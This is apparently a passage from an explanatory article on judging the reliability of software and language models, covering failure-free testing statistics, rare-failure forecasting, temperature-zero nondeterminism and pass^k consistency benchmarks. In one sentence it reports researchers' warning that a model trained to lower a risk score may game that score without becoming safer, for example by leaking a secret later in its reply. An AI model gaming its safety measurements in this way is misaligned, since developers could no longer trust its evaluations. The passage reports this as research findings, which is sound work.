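Testing can confirm a target of 1 in 1,000, but some targets are far too strict to test. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical equipment in airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. That is not absurdly strict, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure. But with no other evidence, a run of successes gives only even odds of another run as long. An assessor would therefore need a billion hours of testing without failure, or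 about 114,000 years on one machine, to have even odds of a billion more.

A confident prior doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini consider an assessor who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours but can test it for only a thousand. They show that the assessor must have believed the odds were close to even before the test began. In one of their examples, the starting probability is 46 percent, so the thousand hours of testing add almost nothing.

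Finding and fixing faults doesn't prove that software is extremely reliable either, because the faults that cause frequent errors turn up first. In one large dataset that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. They suggest designing the system around the software so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. British guidelines for nuclear plants, for example, didn't let designers assume a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, which pushed them toward separate backups.

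Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that the basic message still held, although cheap computing had made very long simulated tests practical. As the number of tests grows, the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment and whatever marks the answers can be trusted. The limit on what anyone can show depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. Littlewood and Strigini rejected a common reading of their earlier work, that it set a fixed limit such as 1 in 10,000.

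A vendor testing an AI system can run a million invoices through it in a weekend, but somebody has to know the right answer to each one to tell whether the system got it right.

### When 250 cases count as ten

The formulas above assume that the cases are independent and representative of the ones still to come, that someone would have noticed a failure, and that nobody left out bad results. The credit note showed why the cases must be representative, but a record can also fail to meet the other three assumptions.

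Independence is the easiest assumption to overlook. Suppose the clerk has checked 250 invoices and found no errors, so the rule of three gives a bound of 1.2 percent on the error rate. The invoices came from ten suppliers, 25 from each, and each supplier uses its own template. If the system's mistakes come only from templates it can't read properly, it gets all of a supplier's invoices right or all of them wrong. Checking more than one invoice per supplier then adds no information, so the clerk has tested only ten templates. The bound on the share of templates that the system misreads is 26 percent.

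If the system misreads one template in ten, it has a 35 percent chance of passing all 250 checks. Treating the invoices as independent would put that chance at less than one in a hundred billion.

The record is useful for the ten familiar suppliers, whose templates evidently work. If the system also makes occasional random slips, the 250 invoices indicate a rate of at most about 1.2 percent. For an eleventh supplier, however, the clerk has only ten relevant cases, one per supplier. Checking one invoice from each of a hundred suppliers would improve on that more than checking another thousand from the same ten.

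Unnoticed failures weaken the record in a similar way. If the clerk's checks catch only half of the errors, a hundred clean results limit the true failure rate to about 6 percent instead of 3. Worse, the checks may be unable to catch any errors at all, perhaps because the clerk compares the system's figures with a ledger that the system filled in. A small chance of this can make a long clean record look suspicious. Before the test, suppose the clerk considers three possibilities:

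- a 75 percent chance that the system is good and fails on 1 invoice in 1,000
- a 20 percent chance that it is poor and fails on 1 in 50
- a 5 percent chance that the checks can't reveal errors

After 100 clean invoices, the clerk's confidence that the system is good and the checks work rises to 90 percent. It falls to 85 percent after 1,000 and to 9 percent after 5,000. By then, even a good system would very probably have made a mistake that working checks would catch, so a record that is still clean suggests that the checks are faulty and would miss any mistake.

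Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, prove a more general version of this result. They model tests in which one failure can make another more or less likely, and they allow the assessor some doubt about whether the tests are independent. Under cautious assumptions, confidence in the system first rises as clean tests accumulate and then falls. Possible explanations they mention include unusually easy tests and undetected failures. In some of their scenarios, a record with a few failures inspires more confidence than a perfect one because it shows that the tests can detect failures. A clerk can get the same reassurance by adding a few wrong figures to the pile and seeing whether the checks catch them.

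Selective reporting can make a poor system look good without any false statement. Suppose a system fails on 1 percent of invoices. If the vendor tests it on three separate batches of 100 and publishes only the best result, the chance of a perfect published score is about 75 percent, compared with 37 percent for a single test. Littlewood and Wright likewise point out that the reactor system would eventually pass the 4,603-demand test if it were retested often enough, whatever its failure rate. A buyer should therefore ask how many tests the vendor ran.

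### What knowledge of the design adds

People don't judge software by its test results alone. A hundred successes should count for more if the developers are competent and the design is sound than if the source is unknown, and the calculation can include this.

Few people can honestly state a full prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Salako and Zhao trace to work by Bishop and colleagues in 2011, requires the assessor to state only what the evidence supports. Many priors fit those statements, and the method uses whichever leads to the least favorable conclusion.

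For example, the clerk may have good reason to be 75 percent confident that the system fails on no more than 1 invoice in 1,000, and may need it to fail on fewer than 1 in 100. The worst prior that fits puts the 75 percent at exactly 1 in 1,000 and the other 25 percent at 1 in 100, where the system is just bad enough to be unacceptable and has the best chance of slipping through the test. After 100 clean invoices, the clerk's confidence that the system is good enough is at least

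$$\frac{0.75\times 0.999^{100}}{0.75\times 0.999^{100}+0.25\times 0.99^{100}} \approx 0.88.$$

With the uniform prior, the probability would be 64 percent, and the clerk would need about 210 clean invoices to reach 88 percent. Knowing the design therefore makes the record count as much as one roughly twice as long.

The conclusion then depends on what justifies the 75 percent. A developer's earlier successes are one possible justification, but Littlewood and Strigini show that they are weaker evidence than they seem. If ten products from the same development process have all met their targets, the rule of succession still gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next one will miss its target. Even that is probably optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.

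Knowledge of the design helps most when a program is simple enough to contain no faults. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, call a system perfect if it will never fail, however long people use it. An assessor can't be sure that a system is perfect but can give it a probability. The advantage is that the claim doesn't weaken with use. For 99 percent confidence of no failure in 100 demands, the failure rate has to be about 1 in 10,000, and for 10,000 demands it has to be about 1 in a million. Someone who is 99 percent confident that the system is perfect can be 99 percent confident of no failure in any number of demands.

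A language model isn't a plausible candidate, because its random draws nearly always leave a wrong figure some probability, however small. Salako and Zhao likewise say that nobody can expect the software in self-driving cars to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. But a short program that blocks any payment that differs from the purchase order might well be perfect. Zhao and colleagues explain a result by Littlewood and Rushby for this kind of pairing, in which harm occurs only if both parts fail:

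$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(\text{the complex part fails}) \times P(\text{the simple part is not perfect}).$$

If the model gets 1 invoice in 100 wrong and the checking program has a 5 percent chance of having a fault, a wrong payment gets through at most about once in 2,000 invoices. The formula is cautious because it assumes that a faulty checker misses all the model's errors. But it holds only if the checker's chance of having a fault is unrelated to which invoices the model gets wrong. For AI systems, then, the engineer's objection is strongest when it concerns the ordinary software around the model.

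### Rare failures under heavy use

A failure rate that hardly matters to one clerk can matter a great deal to a vendor. If a system handles a million invoices a day and fails on one in a million, the chance of at least one failure on any given day is 63 percent. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people now use language models on such a large scale that behavior nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent after release.

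Kim, Gu and colleagues point out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that many benchmarks can no longer distinguish a system that is right 99.9 percent of the time from one that is right 99.999 percent of the time. By the rule of three, showing the higher figure through direct testing takes about 300,000 cases without a failure.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more information from each test case. Two harmful requests may both meet with a refusal on a single run, although one would produce dangerous instructions on 1 run in 100 and the other on 1 in a billion. The first is a near miss, and near misses become more serious in a predictable way as the number of requests grows. The method works like this:

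1. For each test request, estimate the probability $p$ that a run produces the unwanted behavior.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which spreads out probabilities that are all close to zero.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. The points often lie close to a straight line, $\ln(\text{share}) = a\psi + b$.
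4. Extend the line. The worst of $n$ requests should score about as high as the top $1/n$ share, which gives $\psi = -(\ln n + b)/a$.

The mathematics of extreme values gives some reason to expect a straight line. Engineers use the same mathematics to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several versions of Anthropic's Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72 percent over all the sizes they tried. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. This method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

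The overall risk can be high even if each request carries little risk. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing harmful instructions, there is about an 86 percent chance that at least one will.

The forecasts assume that the test requests and the later ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the sources differ, and they never forecast more than a thousandfold increase. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) gave the method a harder test, using real user messages marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one of the worse cases, a forecast from 250 messages for another 2,050 was about sixty times too low.

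They identify two causes. The true scores may curve upward away from the line, or the test may lack a rare kind of request that does much more harm than the others. In one of their experiments, specially optimized attacks made up 0.32 percent of the requests. A test set of 44 usually contained none, and a later set of 891 usually contained at least one. No method can forecast such attacks if the common requests carry no information about them, which is the problem of the eleventh supplier. A forecast from a small test is therefore safer to use as a warning than as reassurance.

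Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 and 60 and also made the worst failures less likely. They caution that a model trained to lower a risk score may lower it without becoming safer, for example by leaking a secret later in its reply, so developers should also check the model with measurements not used in training.

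Other researchers have found ways to do the first step, estimating the probability for each request, with much less computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them when it always picked the most probable token. After 10,000 random runs per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. To avoid so many runs, they alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then correct for the change. If an answer is a thousand times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as a thousandth of an answer. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer runs for the same accuracy. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language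 Models*, sample only from the original model and shift effort toward half-finished answers that seem to be leading to the failure.

A company with enough real traffic can also measure many failure rates directly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes past conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. In a study of about 1.3 million conversations, half of the predicted rates of misbehavior were within a factor of 1.5 of the rates after release, though the worst were off by a factor of about ten. OpenAI says that even at this scale, the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

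The clerk has no such traffic but can still look for near misses by running each of the hundred invoices twenty times. If the system misreads one of them on 1 run in 20, a single run would have had a 5 percent chance of exposing the problem, while twenty runs have a 64 percent chance.

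## Why the same question can get a different answer

Running the same invoice through the model twenty times can expose a near miss because the answers can differ between runs. Some of this variation comes from the random draw of each token, which the temperature setting controls. The rest comes from the computers that run the model, and it can remain even when the user turns the random draw off.

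### What temperature does

The softmax formula from the first section assumed a temperature of 1. With the temperature $T$ written in, a token with score $u_i$ gets the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/T}}.$$

Dividing by a small $T$ widens the gaps between scores, so the leading token becomes more likely. If only two answers are possible and their scores differ by $d$, the higher-scoring one has probability $1/(1+e^{-d/T})$. With a gap of 2, that probability is 88 percent at temperature 1 and 98 percent at temperature 0.5. The table shows how temperature changes the clerk's chance of getting the right figure.

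| Temperature | Right figure scores 2 higher | Right figure scores 2 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 99.97% | 0.03% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the highest-scoring token every time, which programmers call greedy decoding.

The University of New Mexico notes in its teaching material on language models that guides commonly recommend a low temperature for factual work. That is good advice if the right answer usually scores highest. If the right answer leads by 2 on ninety invoices and trails by 2 on ten, accuracy is about 80 percent at temperature 1 and 90 percent at temperature 0. But at temperature 0, the model gets those ten invoices wrong on every run.

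Developers have also been able to set top-k, top-p and a seed. Top-k restricts the draw to the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p restricts it to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. A seed is a starting number for the random number generator, and the same seed produces the same sequence of random numbers.

### How one token changes a long answer

Suppose a supplier sends a document headed "Adjustment to invoice 882", and the model begins by writing what kind of document it is. It gives "credit note" a probability of 0.9 and "invoice" a probability of 0.1. Nearly every likely continuation subtracts the amount from what the company owes if the model has written "credit note", and adds it if the model has written "invoice". Each later step may look almost certain given the text so far, but whether the amount is added or subtracted depended on one random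 draw near the start.

Long answers contain many such draws. If the most probable token has a 99.9 percent chance of being drawn at each of 1,000 steps, the chance of drawing it every time is 37 percent. Most departures change only the wording, but a few, like the one above, change the result.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so identical questions should get identical answers, but in practice they often don't. A graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of a model's arithmetic, has many cores working at once, but the operations that a language model normally uses to produce text don't depend on which core finishes first. In September 2025, Horace He showed in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the usual explanation, that answers differ because the cores finish in a different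 order, was mostly wrong. He ran the same large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result matched to the last bit.

His own explanation has four steps:

1. *Computers round.* They store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits. The order of addition can therefore change the total. With three digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But 4 + 4 is 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. He shuffled eight numbers that should add up to zero 10,000 times and got 102 different totals, all of them tiny.
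2. *The order of addition depends on how many requests the computer processes together.* A server groups requests into batches for speed. With a large batch, each core can do all the additions for its own share of the work. With a small batch some cores would sit idle, so the software splits one long sum among several cores and combines the partial totals, which changes the order.
3. *The batch size depends on how busy the server is.* The clerk's invoice may share a batch with two other requests at seven in the morning and with fifty at noon.
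4. *A tiny difference can reverse a near tie.* If two tokens have almost the same score, a change in the last digit can put the other one ahead. The text then continues from a different token.

The server would give the same results if it received exactly the same set of requests again. But the clerk can't see or control what other customers send, so the variation looks random to the clerk. Mixture-of-experts models have another source of variation. Each token passes through only a few of the model's many subnetworks, and *DiFR* (2025) explains that other requests in the batch can affect which ones it passes through.

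Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by asking an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with answers of 1,000 tokens. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference introduced no error. The 992 must have diverged later, since no answer appeared more than 78 times.

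The fix is to rewrite the software so that it adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, ordinary software might split a sum of 1,000 terms into four pieces of 250, but into a different number of pieces when the server is busier. The new version always uses pieces of 256, leaving a last piece of 232. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

Making the answers repeatable also slowed the system. In a test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first repeatable version. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 60 percent longer than the ordinary software. These figures come from an early demonstration that Thinking Machines Lab had done little to speed up.

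Researchers have since looked for methods that need less computation. In *LLM-42* (2026), the server generates tokens in the usual fast way, checks them using a fixed order of addition, and goes back if the check gives a different token. Only requests that need repeatability are checked, so the extra computation is roughly proportional to their share of the traffic, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Another approach, in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), is to train the model so that near ties between tokens become less common.

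Setting a seed doesn't guarantee the same answer either, because it fixes the random numbers but rounding can still change the probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examines this effect at temperatures above zero. Suppose the model picks the first token for any random number below 0.8808, and the number drawn is 0.8807. If rounding moves the boundary to 0.8806, the model picks the second token for the same random number. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that repeatable output needs both a seed for the draws and a server whose arithmetic doesn't depend on the batch.

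### What providers offer in late 2026

Several large providers have been removing the controls that older advice about temperature relies on.

- **Anthropic.** A request to Claude Sonnet 5.5 that sets temperature, top-p or top-k fails with an error, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* tells developers to remove all three. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells them to leave the settings out. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepted them in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. Where the setting does work, Anthropic warns programmers that even at temperature 0.0 the results "will not be fully deterministic".
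- **Google.** Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores custom values for the same three settings, as Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* explains. Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer, reports that Google plans to make later generations reject them. In 2025 Google offered a seed on its cloud service, with a promise of "best effort" only.
- **OpenAI.** When OpenAI introduced a seed in 2023, it promised "mostly deterministic" output, along with a code that changes when the company alters its servers. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, from October 2025, users reported that the company had deprecated the seed in its older programming interface and left it out of the newer one. An error message in another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, shows that GPT-5 nano accepted only a temperature of 1.
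- **Cohere.** This smaller provider still documents both settings for a model from May 2026. Cohere tells developers that consecutive requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens, but that an update to the model may end this.

An ignored setting is worse than a rejected one, because the request succeeds and nobody notices. This can also happen between the developer and the provider. Anthropic rejects unusual temperatures on Claude Sonnet 5, but OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, drops the setting without warning and forwards the request. A vendor may therefore sincerely tell the clerk that its product runs at temperature zero when the model never receives the setting. The clerk can ask the vendor to submit one long question ten times and show the results. Ten different answers would show that the output isn't repeatable, though ten identical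 ones wouldn't prove that it is.

Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* suggests controlling "determinism" by setting the amount of reasoning and requiring a format for the answer. A required format can ensure that the amount payable always arrives as a number in the right field, but the number can still differ between runs. The model can also change. Since October 8, 2026, Google has automatically sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to its successor, 3.8 Flash.

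A company that needs exactly repeatable answers has the best chance of getting them by running an open model on its own computers. Willison (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, notes that code released by Thinking Machines Lab can run the small open model Qwen3-8B repeatably. A company that runs its own model also decides when the model changes, but it gives up some speed and the use of the strongest commercial models.

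### Why repeatable output can still be wrong

Suppose the clerk's system is perfectly repeatable, so each of the first hundred invoices gets the same figure whenever the clerk submits it again. This guarantees very little about invoice 101, which the system has never processed. Reliability depends on how the system handles new inputs as well as on whether it repeats its answers to old ones.

The repeated answer may also be wrong, as it always was with System C. If the pre-tax figure scores even slightly higher than the correct one, greedy decoding will return the pre-tax figure every time. The output also looks the same whether a figure leads by 51 to 49 percent or by 99.9 to 0.1, whereas twenty runs at temperature 1 would usually show the difference.

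The input also has to be exactly the same. Suppose the supplier resends an invoice with "1440.00" where the original had "1,440.00". To the clerk it's the same invoice, but the model receives different tokens and computes different scores, so it may give a different answer however the server does its arithmetic. The input can change even when the file is identical, for example if the harness adds today's date to the instructions. The clerk can only find out how often such small changes affect the answer by testing.

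Repeatability does remove the clerk's worry about resent invoices, as long as the file is exactly the same and the system hasn't changed.

### When repeatability is worth paying for

Repeatability is most useful for diagnosing errors. If an ordinary system misreads an invoice on 1 run in 50, a developer needs about 150 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the error again. With a repeatable system, one run is enough if the developer saved the complete input. The developer can then change one instruction and know that any difference in the answer comes from that change.

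To check whether a provider ran the model it charged for, an auditor can rerun the request with the same model, software and type of chip and look for an exact match. But real services mix chips and software, as *DiFR* points out, so an honest provider's results may fail this test.

Reproducible results also help developers during reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The software that generates the answers and the software that trains on them can compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. In one experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed partway through without a correction for this mismatch. It ran smoothly with a standard correction, and also when the two programs' results matched exactly.

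Agents are harder to rerun because the data and systems they use have to stay the same, as well as the model. The inbox, the account balance and the supplier's website may all have changed since the original run, and a rerun could send a payment a second time. The company should therefore keep a log of each run, with the complete input, the model version, the result of every tool call and the final action, so that an auditor can see what the agent did even if nobody can reproduce it.

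Some work benefits from variation, such as suggesting ten names for a product. Variation also helps when a system can try again and something else checks the result. If a model writes a correct program on 30 percent of its runs, independently each time, ten runs have a 97 percent chance of including a correct one, and good automatic tests can pick it out. A system that always repeats its first attempt would fail all ten times if that attempt was wrong. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against making language models deterministic at all. That is too sweeping for accounts payable, where a clerk may have to explain a payment a year later. But even there, differences between runs can show the clerk which invoices to check by hand.

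## How to measure consistency

The clerk can run each old invoice several times and count the correct runs to find the invoices on which answers differ. Two common summaries of these counts are *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ runs on a case is correct, and *pass^k*, the probability that all $k$ runs are correct. Both equal accuracy for a single run, but as $k$ grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

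Which measure to use depends on what happens to a wrong answer. A programmer whose tests catch faulty code needs only one good attempt, so pass@k is the useful figure. A clerk who pays whatever amount the system returns needs every run to be right and should use pass^k. The names are easy to confuse, but the figures can be very different. A system with a 50 percent chance of getting each case right on any run has a pass@10 of 99.9 percent and a pass^10 of 0.1 percent.

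### Two systems that are both 90 percent accurate

On every run, System A from the first section gets the same nine out of ten documents right and the other one wrong, while System B gets each document right on 90 percent of its runs.

| | pass@4 | Accuracy | pass^4 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| System B | 99.99% | 90% | 66% | 35% |

B's pass^4 is $0.9^4$, or about 66 percent. Rerunning B helps, because only one document in 10,000 will come out wrong four times in a row, but the clerk still needs a way to identify the right figure, such as checking against a purchase order. Rerunning A wastes money, because it will misread the credit note every time.

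If a system's accuracy is $a$, its pass^k is between $a^k$ and $a$. It equals $a$ if the system always succeeds or always fails on each case, like A, and $a^k$ if the system has the same chance of success on every case, like B. So if we know only that a system is 90 percent accurate, its pass^4 could be anywhere from 66 to 90 percent.

To find out where a system falls, the clerk has to repeat runs. Suppose $c$ out of $n$ runs on an invoice were correct. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, estimate the two probabilities for that case as

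$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick $k$ runs out of $n$. The estimate of pass^k is simply the share of those picks in which every run is correct. If five of six runs are correct, there are 15 ways to pick four runs, and 5 of them leave out the wrong one. That gives a pass^4 of 33 percent, although accuracy on the invoice is 83 percent and pass@4 is 100 percent.

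Estimating pass^k as $(c/n)^k$ gives a result that is too high on average. If a system gets a case right half the time, its true pass^4 is about 6 percent, but this estimate averages 13 percent with six runs.

The clerk then averages the estimates over all the cases. Averaging accuracy first and then taking the fourth power would wrongly give System A 66 percent, as if it were System B. With six runs, the pass^4 estimate for a single case can only be 0, 7, 33 or 100 percent. This is very crude, but the errors tend to even out over a hundred cases.

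### An exam of easy questions

The exam that Kelly and colleagues published in November 2026 is the largest recent test of this kind on simple questions. They work at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research lab, and at Google Cloud, and they wanted to know how often leading models fail at things most people find easy. They built the exam in four steps:

1. They wrote questions that were easy to explain, needed only common sense or a careful look, and would make a model's failure seem absurd. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept 321 questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four runs.
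2. They wrote four variants of each question, changing names, order or layout but keeping the same skill and difficulty. Each variant also had to cause a failure, on a panel that had grown to seven models.
3. Four people answered each original question with pen and paper, and the researchers dropped any that fewer than three of them got right.
4. After an audit for ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys, they kept 136 families of four prompts, or 544 prompts in all. More than half include an image.

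They then ran 18 models six times on every prompt, without tools. For each family of four prompts, they estimated the chance that all sixteen answers would be correct if a model ran four times on each prompt. They call this score "family pass^4". They also estimated the chance that at least one of the sixteen would be correct. The table shows seven of the models, each at its highest tested level of reasoning effort.

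| Model | Accuracy | pass^4 on one prompt | At least one of 16 runs right | All 16 runs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 98.5% | 25.6% |
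| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

Nearly every model could solve nearly every family at least once, but the models differed widely in how many families they solved every time. The gap between the last two columns runs from 7.6 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Small differences in accuracy also become much larger differences in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on accuracy and 29.4 points behind on getting all sixteen right.

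Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability. This is a little generous, because a model that always solves one prompt in a family and never solves the other three still gets full marks for solving the family at least once, though it seems to lack something the other three need. Their breakdown of the shortfall is more informative. Averaged over the models, about half of it came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six runs, like System A with its credit note, and the other half from prompts that a model got right on some runs and wrong on others, like System B.

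Models differ in how much their results vary from run to run. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 97.9 percent of prompts at least once in four runs and 97.5 percent all four times, so its results hardly varied. It fell short of a perfect score because of a small set of prompts that it nearly always got wrong. GPT-6 Luna solved 85.4 percent at least once but 60.9 percent all four times, so a user who reran its failures would often get a different answer.

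Success on one wording was weak evidence of success on the next. Among the twelve best models, 61 to 85 percent of the families with any failure had failures on exactly one of the four prompts. Gemini 4 Carbon got all sixteen runs right for 80.5 percent of families, compared with the 77.4 percent expected if its failures on the four prompts had been unrelated. But the failures weren't random across models. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, in 78 of 108 runs, while the other three prompts together had only 11 failed runs. Something about that variant was hard for models, but the people who audited the questions saw nothing wrong with it.

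### People and models on the same questions

The exam shows that models make mistakes on easy questions, but it doesn't show that they are less consistent than people. On the 136 original questions that made it into the exam, individual people were right 90.8 percent of the time, and the researchers attributed all the misses to human error. The five best models were right on 96 to 98 percent of runs over the full exam. Each person answered a question only once and saw none of the variants, so nobody knows how often a person would get sixteen out of sixteen right. If people's errors were random slips, the figure would be only about 21 percent.

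People and models differ more clearly in which questions they get wrong. In the larger set of 315 candidate questions, people did worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76 percent) and best on visual ones (84 percent). On the final questions, models did best on the mathematical group (98 percent) and worst on the visual one (83 percent). Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Even within the final exam, the questions that all four people solved were no easier for models than those that one person missed. How easy an invoice looks to a clerk is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will handle it correctly, much as Vafa and colleagues found when people guessed which questions a model could answer. Reading text in images was among the easiest categories for people and the hardest for models, which is a concern for anyone submitting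 scans.

Many models let the user set the reasoning effort, which is how much intermediate text the model writes before it answers. Raising it made some models much more consistent. Going from low to the highest effort increased the share of families with all sixteen runs right from 35.3 to 67.6 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 63.1 to 80.5 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, but two other Gemini 4 models gained nothing. The benefit also depended on the task. Gemini 4 Carbon rose from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and rule-following families, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on visual ones. Averaged over all 18 models, extra effort added 5.7 points on reading text in images and 1.9 points on counting objects. More reasoning will probably not fix an error such as misreading a blurry "1" as a "7".

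These percentages don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because the exam includes only questions and variants that some model had failed. When the researchers had to drop a spare variant, they usually dropped the one that models passed most often. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished writing the prompts, which makes the comparison between models fairer but doesn't make the prompts representative of everyday questions. The clerk can use the exam to compare models and see what kinds of tasks cause trouble, but to estimate how often a model will get invoices wrong, the clerk has to test it on invoices.

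### Consistency in agents

Agents can be inconsistent in more ways, because two runs can take different steps, cost different amounts and make different lasting changes. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents on two sets of tasks. The first was 165 questions from GAIA, which require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The second was from τ-bench, where the agent handles requests from simulated airline customers and succeeds if the booking database ends up in the right state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

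They tested each of their four dimensions of reliability in its own way:

- For consistency, they ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.
- For robustness, they wrote five rewordings of each task with realistic typos and abbreviations. They also made tool calls fail at random and changed the format of data, such as "14:00" to "2:00 PM".
- For predictability, they asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100.
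- For safety, they had a language model look through the logs for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount, and rate the harm.

Unlike pass^k, the study's measure of consistent outcomes gives equal credit for steady success and steady failure. A task that succeeds on a share $\hat p$ of its runs scores $(2\hat p-1)^2$, which is 1 when all runs end the same way and 0 when half succeed. If one run out of five ends differently from the rest, the task scores 0.36. Because steady failure counts as consistent, the score is only useful alongside accuracy. An earlier preprint contained a mistake in this calculation, so anyone quoting the study should use the corrected version from ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

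With the corrected formula, outcome consistency was still low for all the models. In the project's online results, Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 13 agents scores between 0.31 and 0.77. Each score matches a whole number of tasks out of 26, so the scores are probably the share of tasks on which every run had the same outcome, without the partial credit in the corrected formula. If so, the most consistent agent had the same outcome every time on 20 tasks, and the least consistent on only 8. Accuracy was a poor guide to consistency. One agent with 78.5 percent accuracy scored 0.50, while another with 32.1 percent scored 0.69, presumably because it repeatedly failed the same tasks. In Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, the agent with the highest score, 0.72, was right only 20 percent of the time.

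The agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more in their approach because they have more ways to do a task.

In the robustness tests, most agents recovered well from failed tool calls and changed formats, but many did worse when the request was reworded, especially on GAIA. Rewording a research question can lead an agent to run a different search, whereas a reworded airline request still leads to one of a few possible actions. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite from tests on programming, data and tool-calling tasks. Agents that coped with rewording did badly when the structure of the task changed, for example when functions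 were renamed, database columns were reordered or decoy tools were added. The two teams used different tasks and different changes, so there is no general rule about which kind of change is more dangerous, and a careful buyer would test both.

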